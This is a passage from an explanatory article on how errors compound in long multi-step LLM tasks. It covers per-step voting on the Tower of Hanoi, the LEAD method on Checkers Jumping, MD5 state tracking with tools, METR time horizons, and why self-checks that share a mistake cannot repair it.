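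When the model wrote "A = 1 + 5", it took the 5 from "B = 5". It could have recalculated B from "B = 2 + 3", but changing the hidden states there had little effect on this step. The model seems to rely on the last written value without checking it.

Llama 3.2 3B can write a wrong value even when a probe can read the right one from its hidden states. In one problem, B was 4 and the probe could read 4, but the model wrote 0. In other wrong answers, the right value had often been readable earlier. This looks like an error in one step, but once the 0 is in the text, every later step that uses B starts from a wrong value.

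### What happens after an inserted error

Whether a long chain can stay mostly right depends on how often the model recovers from an error. In the repair formula from the background section, r is the chance that a step corrects a wrong state. To measure r, researchers would insert one wrong value in the middle of a chain and count how often the model returns to the right one.

The patching experiment comes close, because replacing the hidden states at "B = 5" with those for another number is like inserting an error. The model tended to write the inserted number in the next equation, even though the text still contained both "B = 5" and "B = 2 + 3". But Kudo and colleagues let the model write only one token after each change, so it had no chance to detect the conflict later.

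Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, score a model on altered histories by whether it makes a new mistake, not whether it corrects an old one. In the running total above, a model that goes from 24 to 31 gets full marks for that step, even though its total is still wrong.

Models can reject an inserted error when they have a reason to question it, as in the bar-crawl example from Li, Damianou and colleagues, where the model could still check the original request. These results suggest that r depends heavily on whether the model looks back at something other than the wrong value, but none of them includes an estimate of r.

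### A million moves by voting

Catching errors before the next step begins is one way to avoid repairing them later. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Each move came from a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that isn't trained to reason in writing before it answers. Each prompt contained the puzzle's rules, a strategy that always works, the previous move and the current position. The model returned one move and the new position, both of which went into the next prompt. No call received the rest of the puzzle's history, so earlier reasoning couldn't interfere with later moves.

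For each move, the system kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each vote is right with probability p. If the right answer wins by k votes, reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The original sequence is always (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the reversed one, so

chance that the right answer wins = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

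Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle:

| Accuracy per vote | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical even for very long tasks, as long as the system votes after every step. If it voted on blocks of many moves, few answers would match exactly, and the computation needed would rise exponentially with the length of the block.

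The system also threw away any response that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Responses over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Such responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. Move 10,241 was the hardest and took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one, then reasoned sensibly from the wrong position. This looks more like a base error than a failure to follow the strategy, and voting overcame it only because the correct reading was still the most common.

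A short program can also solve the puzzle. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment shows that models can carry out a plan but doesn't test whether they can find one. In a smaller test, Meyerson and colleagues let the models divide up the work themselves. With enough votes, this system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of multiplications of two six-digit numbers.

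### When the votes share a mistake

Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. With p = 0.4, stopping at a three-vote lead gives the right answer only 23% of the time, compared with 40% from asking once. Stopping at a ten-vote lead gives it less than 2% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this problem in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. It starts with n red checkers on the left of a single row, n blue ones on the right and an empty square between them. The two colours must swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers gave the models a strategy and again used a separate call for each move.

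Most moves were easy for OpenAI's o4-mini, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, there were a few that it got wrong more than half the time. When a checker joined a long row of the same colour, the model often left out a checker and returned a board that was too short. Each disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number, which makes such miscounts less likely. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but didn't test this.

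A high average accuracy can hide a move that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose a model always gets 167 of the 168 moves for n = 12 right, but gets the other one right only 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 99.6%. If the errors were spread evenly across the moves, choosing each move by a three-vote lead would solve the puzzle almost every time. With all the errors on one move, the same voting solves it only 23% of the time.

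Their method, Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD), first asks for the next move several times and accepts the answer if every vote agrees. If not, it asks the model to plan eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before. It discards plans that conflict with moves already made and combines the rest in a vote on the next move. These are the results for o4-mini:

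| Method | Solved, n = 11 | Solved, n = 12 | Tokens per attempt, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 14% | 0% | 0.4 million |
| One move per call, with voting | 76% | 16% | 1.3 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 5.6 million |

LEAD solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, a higher share than with 12. This is easier to explain if success depends on a few difficult positions than if it depends mainly on the length of the solution.

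Most of the improvement came from combining plans that started from different positions. When Pushkin and Abbé used only plans from the current position, success at n = 12 fell to 4%. On one especially hard move at n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when the prompt started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. A different starting position changes the prompt, so the votes are less likely to share a mistake, as when a question is worded in different ways. Different models struggled with different moves, so voting across models might also work.

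LEAD can't recover once it has accepted a wrong move, because it then rejects every plan that disagrees with that move. It can also miss a mistake that all the early votes share. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 at n = 17 that the researchers had to raise the number of early votes from 17 to 70. LEAD then solved 80% of the puzzles, using 43.5 million tokens per attempt.

### Carrying four numbers through 196 calls

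In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had one model manage a long calculation by itself. It had to compute MD5, a standard method for turning a text into a fixed-length code, or digest. MD5 updates four large numbers over 64 rounds, and each round takes three calls to software tools. Two more calls at the start and two at the end bring the total to 196. A single wrong number almost certainly changes the digest, so the model can't guess it or get it nearly right.

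The tools did the arithmetic exactly, so the model, gpt-oss-120b, only had to call them in the right order and copy the right numbers from one call to the next. It got 21 of 34 completed runs right, or 62%. If errors are independent and equally likely on each of a run's 196 calls, that corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs never produced a code, some because the researchers had stopped them during development. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20%. Pai and Xian, who work for the software company LeanMCP, describe the counts as provisional.

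The most common new mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. In seven long runs the model also skipped rounds 40 to 47, and all seven failed. Voting may not remove errors that recur in the same place.

Pai and Xian then replaced the tools with a second copy of the model and took the majority of three answers for each calculation. Voting removed most of the arithmetic slips, such as subtracting a large constant once instead of twice. But the first copy still mixed up its numbers, and the voting didn't cover those steps. Pai and Xian give no success rate for this version.

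The model also needed to see its earlier reasoning. Without it, runs usually broke down within the first 24 calls, even when the same text was moved to the model's visible messages. Hiding earlier turns had helped in the running-total experiment, perhaps because continuing a sum requires only the latest total, while the MD5 task requires the model to keep its place in a long procedure. The model may also have learned during training to rely on having its reasoning in a particular part of the input.

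### Why long tasks can still succeed

METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do by themselves, has found that models can complete increasingly long tasks, whereas they should fail at almost any long task if errors simply compounded. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. Since 2024 the horizon has doubled about every 89 days, compared with every seven months in the earlier METR work that Sinha and colleagues cite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

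That last figure is a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A correction METR published in March 2026 also lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, which is too low for work where a mistake has serious consequences.

Even so, the change is large. If the risk of failure were the same for every minute a human would need for the task, GPT-4's horizon would imply a risk of about 18% per minute, and a 16-hour horizon would imply about 0.07%. Part of the improvement probably comes from fewer mistakes per step. But METR's tasks also differ from the puzzles, where the first uncorrected mistake means failure. In a software task, a model can run the program, read the error message and fix the faulty line.

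Checking can lengthen a run as much as better steps can. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and a check catches and repairs a share c of them before the next step. The rate of remaining errors is then

0.01 × (1 − c)

If a model makes errors on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of them, the rate of unrepaired errors falls to 0.1%, and the number of steps it completes half the time rises from 69 to 693. If it repairs 99%, that number rises to 6,931. So the compounding formula can be correct for unrepaired errors even though models complete long tasks, because they repair most of their errors. METR's horizons don't show how much of the progress comes from such repairs.

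The check has to use information that doesn't depend on the original mistake. Suppose one mistake in ten comes from a wrong belief that the model also uses when it checks. Then c can't exceed 90%, and no amount of rechecking gets the model past 693 steps. Outside feedback can raise this limit, but only by catching mistakes that affect the feedback. A program that uses the wrong opening year for Tower Bridge runs without an error message, and a test that the model writes with the same year will also pass.
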